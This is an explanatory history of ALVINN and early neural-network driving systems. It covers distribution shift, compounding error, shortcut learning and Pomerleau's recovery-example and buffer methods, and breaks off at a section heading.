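# How early learned driving systems exposed distribution shift and shortcut learning

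## What it means to learn steering from examples

ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) was a program that learned to steer a van by imitating examples of correct steering. Dean Pomerleau developed it at Carnegie Mellon University between 1988 and 1995. His doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), reported that it could drive on several kinds of road at up to 55 miles per hour. But the van could go wrong when the road differed from those in the training examples, a problem researchers now call distribution shift. The network also sometimes steered by features that had merely accompanied the right answer, such as the grass beside the road, which researchers now call shortcut learning. They find both problems in learned systems unrelated to driving.

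A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and is made of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by the weights on its incoming connections, adds up the products, passes the sum through a fixed S-shaped curve and sends the result to the next layer. In a road-following network, the first layer holds the brightness of each pixel in a camera image, and the last layer represents a steering direction. The weights start at random values, so the output is meaningless at first. Training adjusts the weights to improve the output, using examples that each pair an image with the right steering direction.

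For each example the computer runs the image through the network, compares the output with the right answer and calculates an error E, commonly the square of the difference. Back-propagation, the training method that Pomerleau used, then works backwards from the last layer to the first and calculates how much E would change if each weight changed slightly. Every weight w takes a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

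new w = w − η × ∂E/∂w

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. If an image shows a road bending left and the output is "straight ahead", the step makes a left turn slightly more likely the next time a similar image comes up. After many thousands of steps, the outputs are close to the correct answers, even though no programmer has specified what a road edge looks like.

A person can supply the answers by driving while a computer stores each camera image with the driver's steering direction. The trained network is a policy, a rule that turns what a system observes into an action. Behaviour cloning means training a policy by supervised learning to output the action an expert took in each recorded situation. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, trace the method back to Pomerleau and see its strength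 in the policy's ability to learn from recordings alone, without acting in the world. If oᵢ is the i-th image, aᵢ the driver's steering and π(oᵢ) the policy's output, training looks for the weights that minimise the sum of (π(oᵢ) − aᵢ)².

That sum measures agreement with the driver on the driver's own images and contains no term for staying on the road. It also depends on the training distribution, which is the range of situations in the training data and how often each occurs. An hour on a dry, mostly straight country road yields thousands of views of straight asphalt from the centre of the lane, a few bends and no snow. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) warns that a policy can achieve a low average error on such data by imitating the common cases very precisely at the expense of the rare and difficult ones.

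### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

A steering network's output moves the car, and the car's new position determines the next image. By contrast, if a network that labels photographs mistakes a dog for a wolf, the next photograph is unaffected. Once the steering network is driving, it encounters situations produced by its own actions rather than by those of the driver in the recordings.

Engineers can test a driving policy in two ways. An open-loop test compares its outputs with recorded answers. In a closed-loop test, the policy drives on a real road or in a simulator, so its actions determine what it sees next.

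A small calculation shows how far the two can diverge. Take a car with a wheelbase of 3 metres on a straight road, travelling at 50 kilometres per hour and recording ten images a second. The correct angle for the front wheels is zero, and the policy outputs one degree to the left on every image, wherever the car is. In an open-loop test the error is one degree on the first image and one degree on the ten-thousandth, since each image comes from the recording regardless of what the policy did with the one before. In closed loop the car moves about half a centimetre to the left before the second image arrives. It also points slightly left by then, and every further image adds to the angle. After s metres the sideways displacement is roughly

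s² × tan(1°) / (2 × 3)

which comes to 29 centimetres after 10 metres and nearly 1.2 metres after 20. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 85 centimetres to spare on each side. It crosses the line after about 17 metres, or 1.2 seconds.

A second policy might err by one degree to the left on one image and one degree to the right on the next. It would get the same open-loop score, but over the same 17 metres it would shift the car by only about seven centimetres. Even the constant bias would do little harm if the policy also steered back whenever the car left the centre. The car would settle slightly to the left, where the correction cancelled the bias. Images from a driver who always stays in the centre provide no evidence of whether a policy steers back in this way.

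Pomerleau recognised early that comparing a network's output with a person's steering, image by image, was an inadequate test. He wrote that it assumes the person is always right, covers only the benign situations that arise while a person drives, and leaves out the vehicle's dynamics. He therefore measured how closely the van followed the centre of a 140-metre stretch of path. He marked the centre with faint paint, hung a tube from the van's rear axle to siphon water out of a bucket, and afterwards measured how far the wet trail lay from the marks. The van was on average 6.9 centimetres from the centre with the network steering at 5 miles per hour, compared with 5.7 centimetres with a human driver.

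*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, by Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), made it clearer how weak the link between the two kinds of test can be. They trained 45 driving networks and tested each in a simulated town, both on recorded images and by letting it drive. Among the better half of the networks, the correlation between the usual steering error on recorded images and the share of successful trips had a strength of only 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect match. Two networks had similar errors on the recordings, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every one, typically because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. The correlation rose to 0.77 when the test images included views from two cameras facing 30 degrees to either side, which supports the idea that a useful test must include views away from the expert's line. Codevilla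 and colleagues had also reasoned, much as in the calculation above, that a steady bias is worse than random errors, so they tried adding up the errors over successive moments. But the resulting score predicted driving no better, so persistent bias is evidently only part of what separates good drivers from bad ones, at least in that simulator.

Ranking driving networks by their error on recorded examples can even reverse their order of driving ability. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) compared a basic version of its network with the full one on 10,000 recorded examples. The basic version had the smaller error but drove far worse.

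Larger models and more data have not closed the gap. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested six leading driving models on turns at junctions. Four of the models had scores on NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark that scores short plans made at or near positions a human driver reached, and they planned 86 to 95 percent of turns successfully. When the six models had to drive through turns in photorealistic simulators, they passed 36 percent on average, even under the more lenient of two scoring rules. Small errors of direction accounted for much of the difference. Rotating the car by four degrees at the entrance to the junction made each model fail between a fifth and a third of the turns it otherwise passed, while moving the car sideways by five centimetres made it fail almost none. The harmful direction differed from model to model, so Gao and colleagues do not offer a single mechanism.

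### Two sources of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in a system's training data and those it encounters in use. Researchers often call this covariate shift when the inputs change. For a driving policy, the shift can come from the world or from the policy itself, and these two sources call for different data.

The scene changes when snow covers the lane markings, low sun throws long shadows over the road, or a concrete barrier replaces the grass verge on a bridge. These changes happen whatever the policy does, and a human driver on the same road would face them too. Engineers can send a driver out in the snow to record the missing images, but they will never record every condition in advance.

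A policy's own mistakes can put the car in unfamiliar situations even when the weather, light and road markings are the same as in training. The car might be 60 centimetres too far left and pointing at the verge, a view that rarely appears in a careful driver's recordings. Pomerleau identified this as a problem with learning from a human driver, because the person keeps to the middle of the road and the examples never show how to get back to it. Another hundred hours from the same driver would mostly add more centred views. Once the car is in an unfamiliar position, the policy may make a worse mistake than the one that led there, which takes the car further off course. Researchers call this process compounding error.

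Measurements by Gao and colleagues show some sign of distribution shift. They checked how often one model's plan, two seconds ahead, left a one-metre corridor around the human driver's path inside a junction. This happened in 2 to 3 percent of images when the model planned from the human driver's positions, and in 12 percent when it planned from positions it had reached by its own driving.

The process can start without a wrong output. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes that the same action in what looks like the same situation can have different results, and that the expert's demonstrations may be imperfect. On a road, a gust of wind or a pothole can put the car in a position the driver was never in. The two sources can also combine. Snow may cause the first bad output, and the car's resulting position may cause the next.

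### Spurious cues and shortcut learning

Many changes to a road do no harm. Whether a particular change matters depends on which features of the image determine the policy's output.

Suppose a tall hedge runs along the right-hand side of every road in the recordings, always at the same distance from the lane. On a bend, the hedge moves across the image with the road, so its position predicts the correct steering direction as reliably as the lane's position does. The hedge is a spurious cue, an input feature that correlates with the right answer in training but is not what makes it right. Back-propagation strengthens the weights on whatever reduces the error, and a large dark hedge may reduce it sooner than a thin painted line. The result is shortcut learning, in which the policy learns to rely on the hedge, performs well on familiar roads, and fails beside open fields with no hedge, even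 though the lane markings are clearly visible.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) collected cases of the same pattern from many fields in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. Image classifiers that did well on cows in pastures failed on cows at the beach, because they had learned to use grass as a predictor of "cow". A network for detecting pneumonia in X-rays was identifying the hospital, partly from a metal token on the scan, and did much worse on scans from new hospitals. Geirhos and colleagues also built a toy example, training a network to separate pictures of stars from pictures of moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. Accuracy was high on new pictures with the same arrangement and fell to chance when the positions changed. Shape, location and the number of white pixels would all have given the right answers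 in training, so no test on pictures of the same kind could have shown which rule the network was using.

A closed-loop driving test is therefore not sufficient either. A policy that steers by a hedge may drive beside it for miles without a fault and fail only on a different road. Sometimes, though, the policy's own driving changes the cue, so the shortcut and the distribution shift contribute to the same failure. In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) argue that imitators often rely on features that predict the expert's decisions very well in the recordings but change sharply once the imitator is making the decisions.

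### The Navlab and its hand-programmed rivals

Pomerleau's main test vehicle was the Navlab, a Chevrolet van that Carnegie Mellon had converted into a mobile laboratory. It carried colour cameras, a laser scanner for measuring distances and, by 1992, three Sun workstations. A computer could operate the steering wheel and accelerator, or a person could drive the van normally. Researchers could therefore record a human driver and, minutes later, give control of the same van to a network trained on the recording.

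Programmers wrote the steering rules for most other road-following systems of the time, rather than having the systems learn from examples. According to Pomerleau, they usually decided which features of the image mattered, wrote detectors for them, and then wrote a rule that turned the features' positions into a steering direction. The defence contractor Martin Marietta, for instance, built a vehicle whose software subtracted the red part of the image from the blue, took the largest bright region to be the road and steered for its centre. The vehicle reached 20 kilometres per hour on straight, empty stretches of a single-lane road.

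VaMoRs, a five-ton van that Ernst Dickmanns and his group built at the university of the German armed forces in Munich, was much faster. *Autonomous High Speed Road Vehicle Guidance by Computer Vision* (Dickmanns and Zapp, 1988) described how it tracked the markings at the edges of the road, using models of the road's curvature and the laws of perspective. In 1987 it reached its top speed of 96 kilometres per hour on an empty stretch of Autobahn. It had little computing power on board, even for the period. According to a paper in *XVIIth ISPRS Congress (Part B5)*, the proceedings of a photogrammetry conference, one personal computer and a set of simple processor boards were enough because the built-in models of the road and its motion limited the possible interpretations of the images.

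Those models were also a limitation. Pomerleau objected that such systems needed strong edges in the image, and that faded paint, cracked pavement and heavy shadow often obscured them. Each new type of road also required new programming, whereas a network could learn it from examples. He conceded that if a road differed from a familiar one only in being twice as wide, a programmer could tell a conventional system to look for the same markings in a different place, while ALVINN would need a newly trained network. Another advantage of conventional systems, directly relevant to shortcuts, was that their programmers had chosen the features and so knew what they were. With a trained network, someone first had to find out which features it used.

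## 1988–1989: A network trained on artificial roads

*ALVINN*, a paper Pomerleau presented in Denver in November 1988, described the first version of the network, which learned from computer-drawn images of roads. A geometric rule, rather than a human driver, supplied the correct steering. The network then drove the Navlab along a real path through a wood.

### The 1988 network

The input layer had 1,217 units. A 30 by 32 grid of 960 units held a coarse video image. Pomerleau used only the blue part of the colour signal because it gave the strongest contrast between the road and its surroundings. Another 256 units, in an 8 by 32 grid, held readings from the laser scanner, with higher values for nearer objects. The last unit recorded whether the road had been lighter or darker than the ground beside it in the previous image. Every input unit connected to all 29 units of a hidden layer, and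 each hidden unit connected to all 46 output units, so training had to set about 36,600 weights.

Forty-five of the output units represented steering directions, from sharp left through straight ahead to sharp right. The last one indicated whether the road was lighter or darker than its surroundings in the current image. During driving, the computer passed this value to the matching input unit for the next image.

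Pomerleau defined the correct direction as the arc that would bring the van to the centre of the road 7 metres ahead. If the road is straight and the van is parallel to it but half a metre too far left, the correct direction is a gentle right turn with a radius of about 49 metres. The rule thus gave a correction whenever the van was out of position.

The network had to produce this answer as a "hill" of activity across nine neighbouring output units. The target was 1.00 for the centre unit and fell on each side to 0.89, 0.61, 0.32 and 0.10. All the other steering units had a target of zero. On the road, the van steered in the direction represented by the most active unit.

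In his thesis, Pomerleau explained why he preferred a hill to two simpler schemes. The first activates only one unit for each direction. A tiny shift of the road in the image can then move the correct answer to the next unit, so two almost identical images need quite different outputs. With a hill, the outputs for neighbouring directions overlap. The second scheme uses a single output whose value runs from left to right. If some features of an image indicate a sharp left turn and others a sharp right, they cancel out and the van goes straight. Pomerleau compared the three schemes on 66 images of a real road, using later networks. The average steering error was 34 percent higher with one active unit than with a hill, and 59 percent higher with a single output.

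### Drawing the training data

Pomerleau avoided real images for practical reasons. He needed many of them, taken under many conditions, and changing the camera's angle would have meant collecting them all again. He later added that people doubted whether neural networks could guide a robot, so he wanted to show in simulation first that they could. He also believed at the time that only artificial images could provide enough variety.

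His program drew a stretch of road from above, then used a model of the camera to work out how it would look from the van. It also produced a matching laser image. Nearly 200 parameters controlled the images. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989), a longer report under the same title, lists the most important ones, including the width and curvature of the road, the brightness of the road and the ground on each side, the shadows, the obstacles and the van's position relative to the road's centre. Varying the parameters at random produced 1,200 images. Because the program had placed both the road and the van, it could calculate the correct steering for each image exactly. At such a low resolution, he found it difficult to tell the artificial roads from real ones.

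The network went through the whole training set about 40 times. Pomerleau later wrote in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that drawing the images took six hours of computing, and that training the network took 45 minutes on the Warp, a parallel supercomputer on board the Navlab.

He tested the trained network in three ways. In an open-loop test on new artificial images, its output was within two units of the correct one about 90 percent of the time. In a closed-loop test, the road generator moved the scene in response to the network's steering, and the network drove several miles without leaving the simulated road. Finally, the network steered the Navlab accurately along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus, on a sunny autumn day, at half a metre per second.

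Carnegie Mellon's best conventional vision program drove the same course about as accurately as ALVINN and twice as fast, but it ran on the Warp, while ALVINN ran on an ordinary Sun workstation. Networks trained on artificial roads later reached 1.8 metres per second on a 400-metre campus path in sunshine, rain and snow. This was good evidence that training on artificial roads could carry over to a real one, although it came from a single short, one-lane path. Pomerleau wrote in 1988 that a fair comparison with other systems would need far more testing.

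### Sharp curves and forks

The artificial images differed from the real road, and this distribution shift often led to poor driving. Pomerleau reported that if the artificial roads had gentler curves than the test road, the network "would become confused when presented with a sharp ...".

He did not explain what went wrong inside those networks, but the training targets may explain it. A steering unit had a target above zero only when the correct direction was its own or one of the four nearest on each side. If the training set contains few sharp turns, back-propagation mostly trains the units for sharp turns to stay off. A later experiment in Pomerleau's thesis is consistent with this explanation. He trained a network on images of a real road that had straight stretches and right turns but no left turns, then measured its outputs for roads at many positions and angles. When the correct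 direction was a left turn, the network strongly suppressed the correct unit.

A programmer could add sharper curves to the generator, but only after learning that they were missing. Thorpe and Kanade (1990) considered this a serious weakness in *First Year End Report for Perception for Outdoor Navigation*, an account of Carnegie Mellon's wider research on driving. They accepted that the artificial roads had shown that a neural network could control a robot vehicle, but thought the method had replaced the problem of recognising roads with that of drawing them. Drawing was easier, at least for simple roads in a park, but a person still had to make sure that the drawings covered everything the van would encounter. Pomerleau similarly thought that multi-lane and off-road driving would require prohibitively complex generators. In June 1989 the project began training on real camera images while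 a person drove.

Forks in the road caused a different problem. The network could produce two separate hills of activity, one for each branch. Suppose the left branch peaks at 0.80 and the right at 0.78. The van starts to turn left, but in the next image the values might be 0.77 and 0.79, and it turns right. Pomerleau reported that the steering often swung back and forth like this. The network had no record of which branch it had been following, because the only information it carried from one image to the next was the relative brightness of the road. More pictures of forks would not have been enough, since both branches are roads and the image does not show which one the van should take. Pomerleau hoped eventually to add a map.

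### How the training roads shaped the hidden units

To examine what the network had learned, Pomerleau drew the weights of individual hidden units as pictures, with each weight at the position of its pixel. The pictures depended heavily on the roads in the training set.

When all the training roads had the same width, most hidden units became filters for whole roads. A typical unit responded to a light, road-shaped area on the left of the image by strengthening the outputs for a sharp left turn. Many units responded to two or three road positions and supported a different steering direction for each.

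When road widths varied widely, a typical unit detected only one edge of the road. The left edge alone does not determine the correct direction, because roads of different widths can share a left edge but have different centres. If one road is 3 metres wide and the other 5, their centres are a metre apart. The left-edge unit that Pomerleau showed therefore supported a broad range of directions, and units that detected the right edge narrowed that range. When the width was fixed, separate edge detectors were unnecessary because the position of the whole road determined the correct direction.

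Pomerleau saw this dependence on the training set as a major advantage. In his words, "the data, not the programmer" determined which features mattered. Once he had a realistic road generator, half an hour of training produced a network that drove fairly well, whereas his colleagues had spent many months developing and tuning conventional programs that performed about as well. He also imagined a system that would learn new features whenever driving conditions changed.

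But a person had still chosen the range of road widths, and that choice determined which features were reliable. A network trained on a single width could achieve low error with filters that fitted only that width. Inspecting the weight pictures was an imperfect way to notice this. In his thesis, Pomerleau described an edge-detecting unit that also had large weights from the far right-hand column of the image, which did not fit his interpretation. He concluded that such pictures could only roughly explain what a unit was doing.

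### An input to copy and an input to ignore

The brightness unit could have led the network to learn a shortcut, which Pomerleau acted to prevent. The network had to output whether the road was lighter or darker than its surroundings in the current image, and one of its inputs gave the answer for the previous image. The relation rarely changes from one image to the next, so this input almost always equalled the correct output. Back-propagation could therefore have reduced the error by strengthening a path from that input to that output, without the network learning anything about how to judge the road's brightness from the camera.

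Copying would have worked in training, where the input was correct, but not on the road, where the input was the network's own previous output. If a copying network had output "darker" on a light road, it would have received "darker" as its next input and repeated the mistake, whatever the camera showed.

To stop the network from copying the input unit, Pomerleau gave the unit random values early in training. These values matched the correct output only by chance, so copying them no longer reduced the error and the network had to use the image. Once it had learned to, he replaced the random values with the correct ones for the previous image. He wrote that the network could then use this extra information to steer better.

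He did not report a comparison with a network trained without the random phase, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The link between the brightness input and output also remained. In one trained hidden unit he illustrated, a signal that the road had been lighter in the previous image still favoured the answer "lighter" for the current one, alongside the evidence from the camera. In 1990, Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* described a simpler design without the brightness unit. Accurate road following did not need the unit, and it had no meaning off the road. Decades later, researchers encountered the same problem in networks that could copy the driver's previous action.

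The laser scanner mattered little for road following. Pomerleau replaced its input with a constant image containing no obstacles, left the video input as it was, and noticed no loss in driving performance. He gave no measurements, and he expected the laser to be much more important off the road, where avoiding obstacles would matter more. The test still provided direct evidence about what the network relied on. An observer who looked only at the weights might have concluded that the network needed the laser to find the road. The laser's weights were small, but they formed a sensible pattern, in which obstacles beside the expected road increased a hidden unit's activity and obstacles on the road reduced it. The 1990 design used either the camera or the laser, since one sensor was enough for each task.

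### The need for examples of recovery

In 1988, Pomerleau was already planning to train ALVINN on real images while a person drove the Navlab. He expected this to let the network adapt to the road it was on, but he foresaw that the person's driving might include too few of the conditions the network would later face, and too few mistakes.

The artificial roads had avoided the second difficulty, because the generator could place the van to one side of the road and the 7-metre rule then supplied the arc back to the centre. Pomerleau warned that the network must see how to return to the centre after a mistake, as well as how to drive accurately. Recordings of a careful driver would lack views from the side of the road, so he suggested starting the training with artificial images.

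## 1990–1992: Learning from a human driver who makes no mistakes

By 1990, Pomerleau could obtain views from the side of the road without drawing artificial ones. His program took a real camera image and calculated how the road would look from a slightly different position. With this method, ALVINN could learn to follow a road from about five minutes of a person's driving. Pomerleau called it training "on-the-fly" because the network learned while the person drove.

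Learning from real images had been much slower at first. In the podcast *The History of Machine Learning with Tom Mitchell* (2026), Pomerleau recalls that a person would drive the van along a path in a Pittsburgh park, and the computer would then process the recording overnight.

The 1990 network was also much smaller than the first. It had 960 input units, five hidden units and 30 output units, so training had to set 4,950 weights instead of about 36,600. For his thesis, Pomerleau tried networks with up to 70 hidden units and up to two hidden layers. None performed significantly better than a network with a single layer of four hidden units, so he looked for improvements elsewhere, including in the training data.

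### What a good driver leaves out

The simplest form of on-the-fly training is live behaviour cloning, in which each new example pairs the latest camera image with the person's current steering. Pomerleau saw two problems with it. One, which he had foreseen in 1988, was the lack of examples showing how to recover from mistakes.

The other problem was that the network could forget. If a drive ended on a long straight stretch, the network received many nearly identical images, all with the answer "straight ahead". Back-propagation kept training the units for sharp turns to stay off. Any images of bends from a few minutes earlier no longer affected the training, so nothing counteracted this. Pomerleau wrote that the network would "forget" what it had learned about curves and learn to always steer straight ahead.

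He traced both problems to the same requirement: back-propagation needs examples that represent the whole task.

### Why the driver did not swerve

Pomerleau first considered asking the driver to swerve, so that the training data would include examples of steering back to the centre. But the data would also include the driver steering away from the centre, and behaviour cloning treats every recorded action as correct. Someone would have to switch the learning off while the van left the centre and on again for the return, which he thought was possible but wanted to avoid because of the manual work. The driver would also have to swerve in many different circumstances for the network to learn a general rule, which would take a long time and be dangerous in traffic.

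In a later method, *DART* (2017), a computer causes the disturbance by adding noise to the commands of a human or software supervisor performing a task, so the recording includes the supervisor's corrections. The supervisor doesn't have to make mistakes on purpose, and nobody has to switch the learning on and off. On average, performance was 62 percent better than with ordinary behaviour cloning. The noise must have a suitable size and direction, but a little can be enough. On a task with a simulated humanoid, the noise reduced the supervisor's own score by only 5 percent. On a public road, though, even a small disturbance to the steering would be risky.

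*Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) is closer to what Pomerleau chose. It calculates the noise offline, in a simulator, so the expert can give clean demonstrations without interruption. It then generates artificial recovery examples to match the trained policy's failures, as part of DAgger, an algorithm in which an expert supplies answers for situations the learner has reached. Pomerleau's program also generated recovery examples artificially, but he chose the range of errors himself, by trial.

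### Moving the camera in software

Pomerleau's program made 14 more images from each camera image. Each new image showed the road as it would look if the van were further to one side and pointing in a slightly different direction.

The program used the camera's known height and angle and treated the ground as flat. To fill in each pixel of a new image, it calculated which point on the ground that pixel should show, found that point in the original image, and copied its brightness. The pairs of new and original pixels are always the same for a given shift and rotation, so the program could calculate them in advance. ALVINN already had to reduce every camera image to 30 by 32 pixels, so it could make a shifted copy by sampling different pixels during that reduction. This took no longer than reducing an ordinary image.

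Pomerleau found that ordinary hills and dips in the road did not matter much, but missing ground was more of a problem. If the viewpoint moves a metre to the right, the new image should include a strip of ground that the camera never saw. The program had to estimate what was there, and its first method smeared the road markings sideways, which gave the network a new spurious cue.

The flat-ground assumption did not work for the laser scanner's distance images, where the important objects stand above the ground. In a shifted copy, the base of a tree moved further than its top, so the tree leaned. Since each pixel in these images recorded a distance, Pomerleau could use that distance to calculate how far to shift the pixel. A network trained this way learned to drive along a street at a set distance from the parked cars. Another, trained on about five minutes of a person's off-road driving,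 learned to steer around trees and rubbish bins.

Pomerleau changed the size of the shifts over the years. In 1990, he used random sideways shifts of up to 1.25 metres and rotations of up to six degrees. His *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* described a simpler version without rotations, which shifted each image seven times to either side in steps of 25 centimetres. His thesis kept the six-degree rotations but limited the shifts to 0.6 metres. According to his *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving*, even a shift of that size moved the road about a third of the way across the bottom of the picture. The limits also determined which errors the network could learn to correct. The thesis version's examples did not cover a van that was a full metre from the driver's line.

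### Correcting the steering direction

Each altered image also needed a new steering direction. If the person was driving straight ahead and the program moved the viewpoint half a metre to the left, steering straight ahead would keep the van half a metre off course.

Pomerleau calculated the correct steering for the recovery examples with a method called pure pursuit, in which a vehicle steers towards a point on its path some distance ahead. Coulter (1992), in *Implementation of the Pure Pursuit Path Tracking Algorithm*, traces the method to the Terragator, a six-wheeled robot of the early 1980s. Engineers at Carnegie Mellon had devised it to calculate the arc that would bring the robot back onto a path, which is what a recovery example has to show.

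Suppose the van is at point A when the camera takes the image. Pomerleau assumed that the person's current steering would bring the van to the centre of the road a certain distance ahead, at a target point T. The altered image shows the view from another point, B, so the correct answer is the arc from B to T. His thesis gives three formulas for finding it:

d_p = r_p − √(r_p² − l²)

d = cos θ (d_p + s + l tan θ)

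r = (l² + d²) / 2d

The symbols have these meanings:

- l is the lookahead distance, which is how far ahead the target lies.
- r_p is the radius of the arc along which the person is steering.
- d_p is how far to the side of T the van would end up if it drove straight ahead from A for the distance l.
- s is the sideways distance from A to B.
- θ is the angle between the van's heading at A and its heading at B.
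- d is how far to the side of T the van would end up if it drove straight ahead from B for the distance l.
- r is the radius of the new steering arc, from B to T.

Here s and θ are positive if they take the van further from the target and negative if they bring it closer.

The formula for r comes from Pythagoras' theorem. The van starts its arc pointing straight ahead, so the centre of the arc is directly to its side, at a distance r. The target is l metres ahead and d metres to that side. This gives r² = l² + (r − d)², which simplifies to 2rd = l² + d².

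Take a person who is driving straight ahead, with a lookahead of 20 metres. The person's arc has an infinite radius, so d_p is zero. If the program shifts the viewpoint by 0.5 metres without rotating it, d is also 0.5 metres, and

r = (20² + 0.5²) / (2 × 0.5) = 400.25 metres

The correct steering is therefore a gentle turn back towards the centre, with a radius of about 400 metres. If the program rotates the view by six degrees without shifting it, d is about 2.1 metres and the radius is about 97 metres, so the network has to learn a much sharper correction.

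On a bend, the new answer has to follow the curve of the road and also steer the van back to the person's path. If the person is following a bend with a radius of 100 metres, d_p is about 2 metres. When the program moves the viewpoint half a metre towards the outside of the bend, the van has to turn more sharply, with a radius of 81 metres. When it moves the viewpoint half a metre towards the inside, the turn is gentler, with a radius of 132 metres.

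The lookahead distance determines how quickly the van returns to the centre. With the 7 metres Pomerleau had used for the artificial roads, a half-metre error required a turning radius of 49 metres instead of 400. Coulter explains that a short lookahead makes a vehicle swing from side to side around its path, while a long one brings it back more smoothly but makes it worse at following tight curves. Pomerleau found by trial that a lookahead equal to the distance the van covers in two to three seconds gave stable steering from 5 to 55 miles per hour. That is roughly 4.5 to 7 metres at the lowest speed and 50 to 75 metres at the highest. During training, the person drove at about the speed the network would later use.

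When the formulas gave a turn too sharp for the network's outputs to represent, usually one with a radius below 30 metres, the program discarded that shift and rotation and chose new ones at random. This removed unlikely situations, such as a van far to the left of the road and heading sharply further left, so the small network could use its capacity for plausible ones.

Neither the image calculation nor the steering formulas depended on the type of road, which Pomerleau considered a major strength. Nobody had to specify whether the painted lines or the edge of the asphalt mattered, because the program moved everything in the image together. The artificial road generator, by contrast, had required a detailed description of what a road looked like.

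But the altered images had the same weather, light and verge as the original, so they gave the network examples of errors it might make but not of the changes it might meet on a different road. The steering formulas also relied on the driver to steer well. If the driver's attention lapsed and the van headed for the verge, the target point was in the wrong place, and all 14 copies received wrong answers.

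### Keeping a varied set of examples

Altered images alone could not prevent forgetting. When the van is in a long right-hand bend, the 14 altered copies of each image call for a range of steering directions, but the average is still a right turn. Pomerleau therefore kept 200 examples in a buffer and trained the network on all of them each time, along with the newest ones. Each new camera image added 15 examples, the original and its 14 copies, so the program had to remove 15 old ones, and he tried four ways of choosing which.

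The simplest way to make room in the buffer was to remove the oldest training examples, but during a long right turn the buffer gradually filled up with right turns. Removing examples at random slowed this but did not stop it.

Pomerleau then tried removing the examples on which the network made the smallest errors, to keep those it had not yet learned. This also preserved the driver's mistakes, because if the person had briefly steered the wrong way, that example would stay in the buffer until the network learned to make the same mistake. Also removing the examples with the largest errors would have solved this, but it would have removed correct answers to unfamiliar images too. In an early version of the method, he compromised by removing the ten examples with the smallest errors and five others at random.

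The rule he finally preferred kept the average steering direction in the buffer as close as possible to straight ahead. If the buffer contained too many right turns and a left turn arrived, the program removed a right turn. If the average was already straight ahead, it removed an old example whose steering direction was similar to the new one's. Images from a long straight road would then replace other images of straight driving, and the images of bends would stay in the buffer.

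This rule assumed that left and right turns are equally common in the long run, which is reasonable for most roads but would be wrong for a circuit that the van always drove in the same direction. The rule was also based only on steering. If the van had passed through a short stretch of deep shadow, the rule would not have protected those images from removal.

In each cycle, the system took an image, made the 14 copies, updated the buffer and ran back-propagation once on all 200 examples. A cycle took about 2.5 seconds on the van's three workstations. After roughly 100 cycles, or four minutes of driving, the network was ready to steer. By then it had learned from about 100 camera images and 1,400 altered copies. Examples stayed in the buffer for an average of 13 cycles, or 33 seconds, but the replacement rule could keep an unusual one for much longer.

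Separate networks learned to follow a single-lane dirt road, a paved cycle path, a two-lane suburban street and a two-lane highway with painted lines. Pomerleau also trained a network in daylight to drive at night, using the brightness of the laser scanner's reflected light instead of camera images. The scanner supplied its own light, so its images looked the same at any time of day, which removed the distribution shift between day and night. After a person had driven 300 metres in daylight, the network could follow the road at 6 miles per hour in total darkness.

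### The three-network test

To test how much the altered images and the buffer helped, Pomerleau trained three networks on the same 150-metre stretch of a paved, single-lane cycle path, which ended in a long right turn. Each network then steered the van at 4 miles per hour along a different 100-metre section, which had a straight part and turns in both directions. He measured how far the van was from the centre of the path.

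| Altered images | Buffer | Average position | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Left the path on the right | – |
| Yes | No | 28.9 cm right of centre | 62.7 cm |
| Yes | Yes | 2.7 cm right of centre | 14.8 cm |
| No | Yes | No test | – |

The standard deviation measures how much the van's position varied around its average. With altered images and no buffer, the van stayed on the path but wandered widely. Adding the buffer reduced this variation by about three quarters and almost eliminated the bias to the right.

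The three networks differed in the range of situations they were trained on and how often each occurred. The amount of training does not explain the improvement, because all three processed the same number of images, counting repeats and altered copies. The most accurate network used the fewest camera images, since it went through its whole buffer before taking a new image.

It is harder to say how much the recovery examples contributed. Pomerleau blamed the first network's failure on the right turn at the end of the training stretch. By his account, the network learned that turn too well, forgot how to do anything else, and steered right everywhere. If so, the van might have left the path even with a few recovery examples from earlier in the drive.

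The altered images could have helped in two ways. They showed the network how to return to the centre, and they mixed other steering directions into the long right turn, which would have reduced the forgetting. Testing a network with a buffer of unaltered images would have helped to separate these effects. If that network had followed the path well, most of the benefit would probably have come from preventing forgetting. If it had started well but failed to correct a small error, the recovery examples would have looked essential. Pomerleau did not run this test, so his results support the combination of the two methods but do not isolate the value of recovery examples. They also come from only one network of each kind, on one path.

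### Comparison with a human driver

In his test with the water trail, Pomerleau compared the driving of a network trained with both methods to that of the person who had trained it. He measured the direction of the van's errors as well as its average distance from the centre. Over three runs, the network's average position was 1.6 centimetres right of centre, with a standard deviation of 7.2 centimetres. The person's average position was 4.0 centimetres right of centre, with a standard deviation of about 5.5 centimetres.

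The network was almost as steady as the person, at least at 5 miles per hour on a quiet path. The standard deviation of the van's position was half the 14.8 centimetres of the best network in the earlier test, although the path and the training method were the same. Pomerleau attributed the difference to fallen leaves, far more of which had covered the path in the earlier test. A change in the surface's appearance could therefore double the variation in the van's position, even when the network had plenty of recovery examples.

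The human driver kept slightly to the right, apparently after misjudging where the middle of the van was. Pomerleau thought that the network had learned its own rightward bias from this. The network's bias was smaller, but the difference was not statistically significant. Altered images could not have corrected the driver's mistake, because the program used the driver's own steering to decide where the centre of the road was. They taught the network to return to the line the driver had taken, even if that line was a few centimetres off.

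## 1991–1993: Steering by grass, ditches and image artefacts

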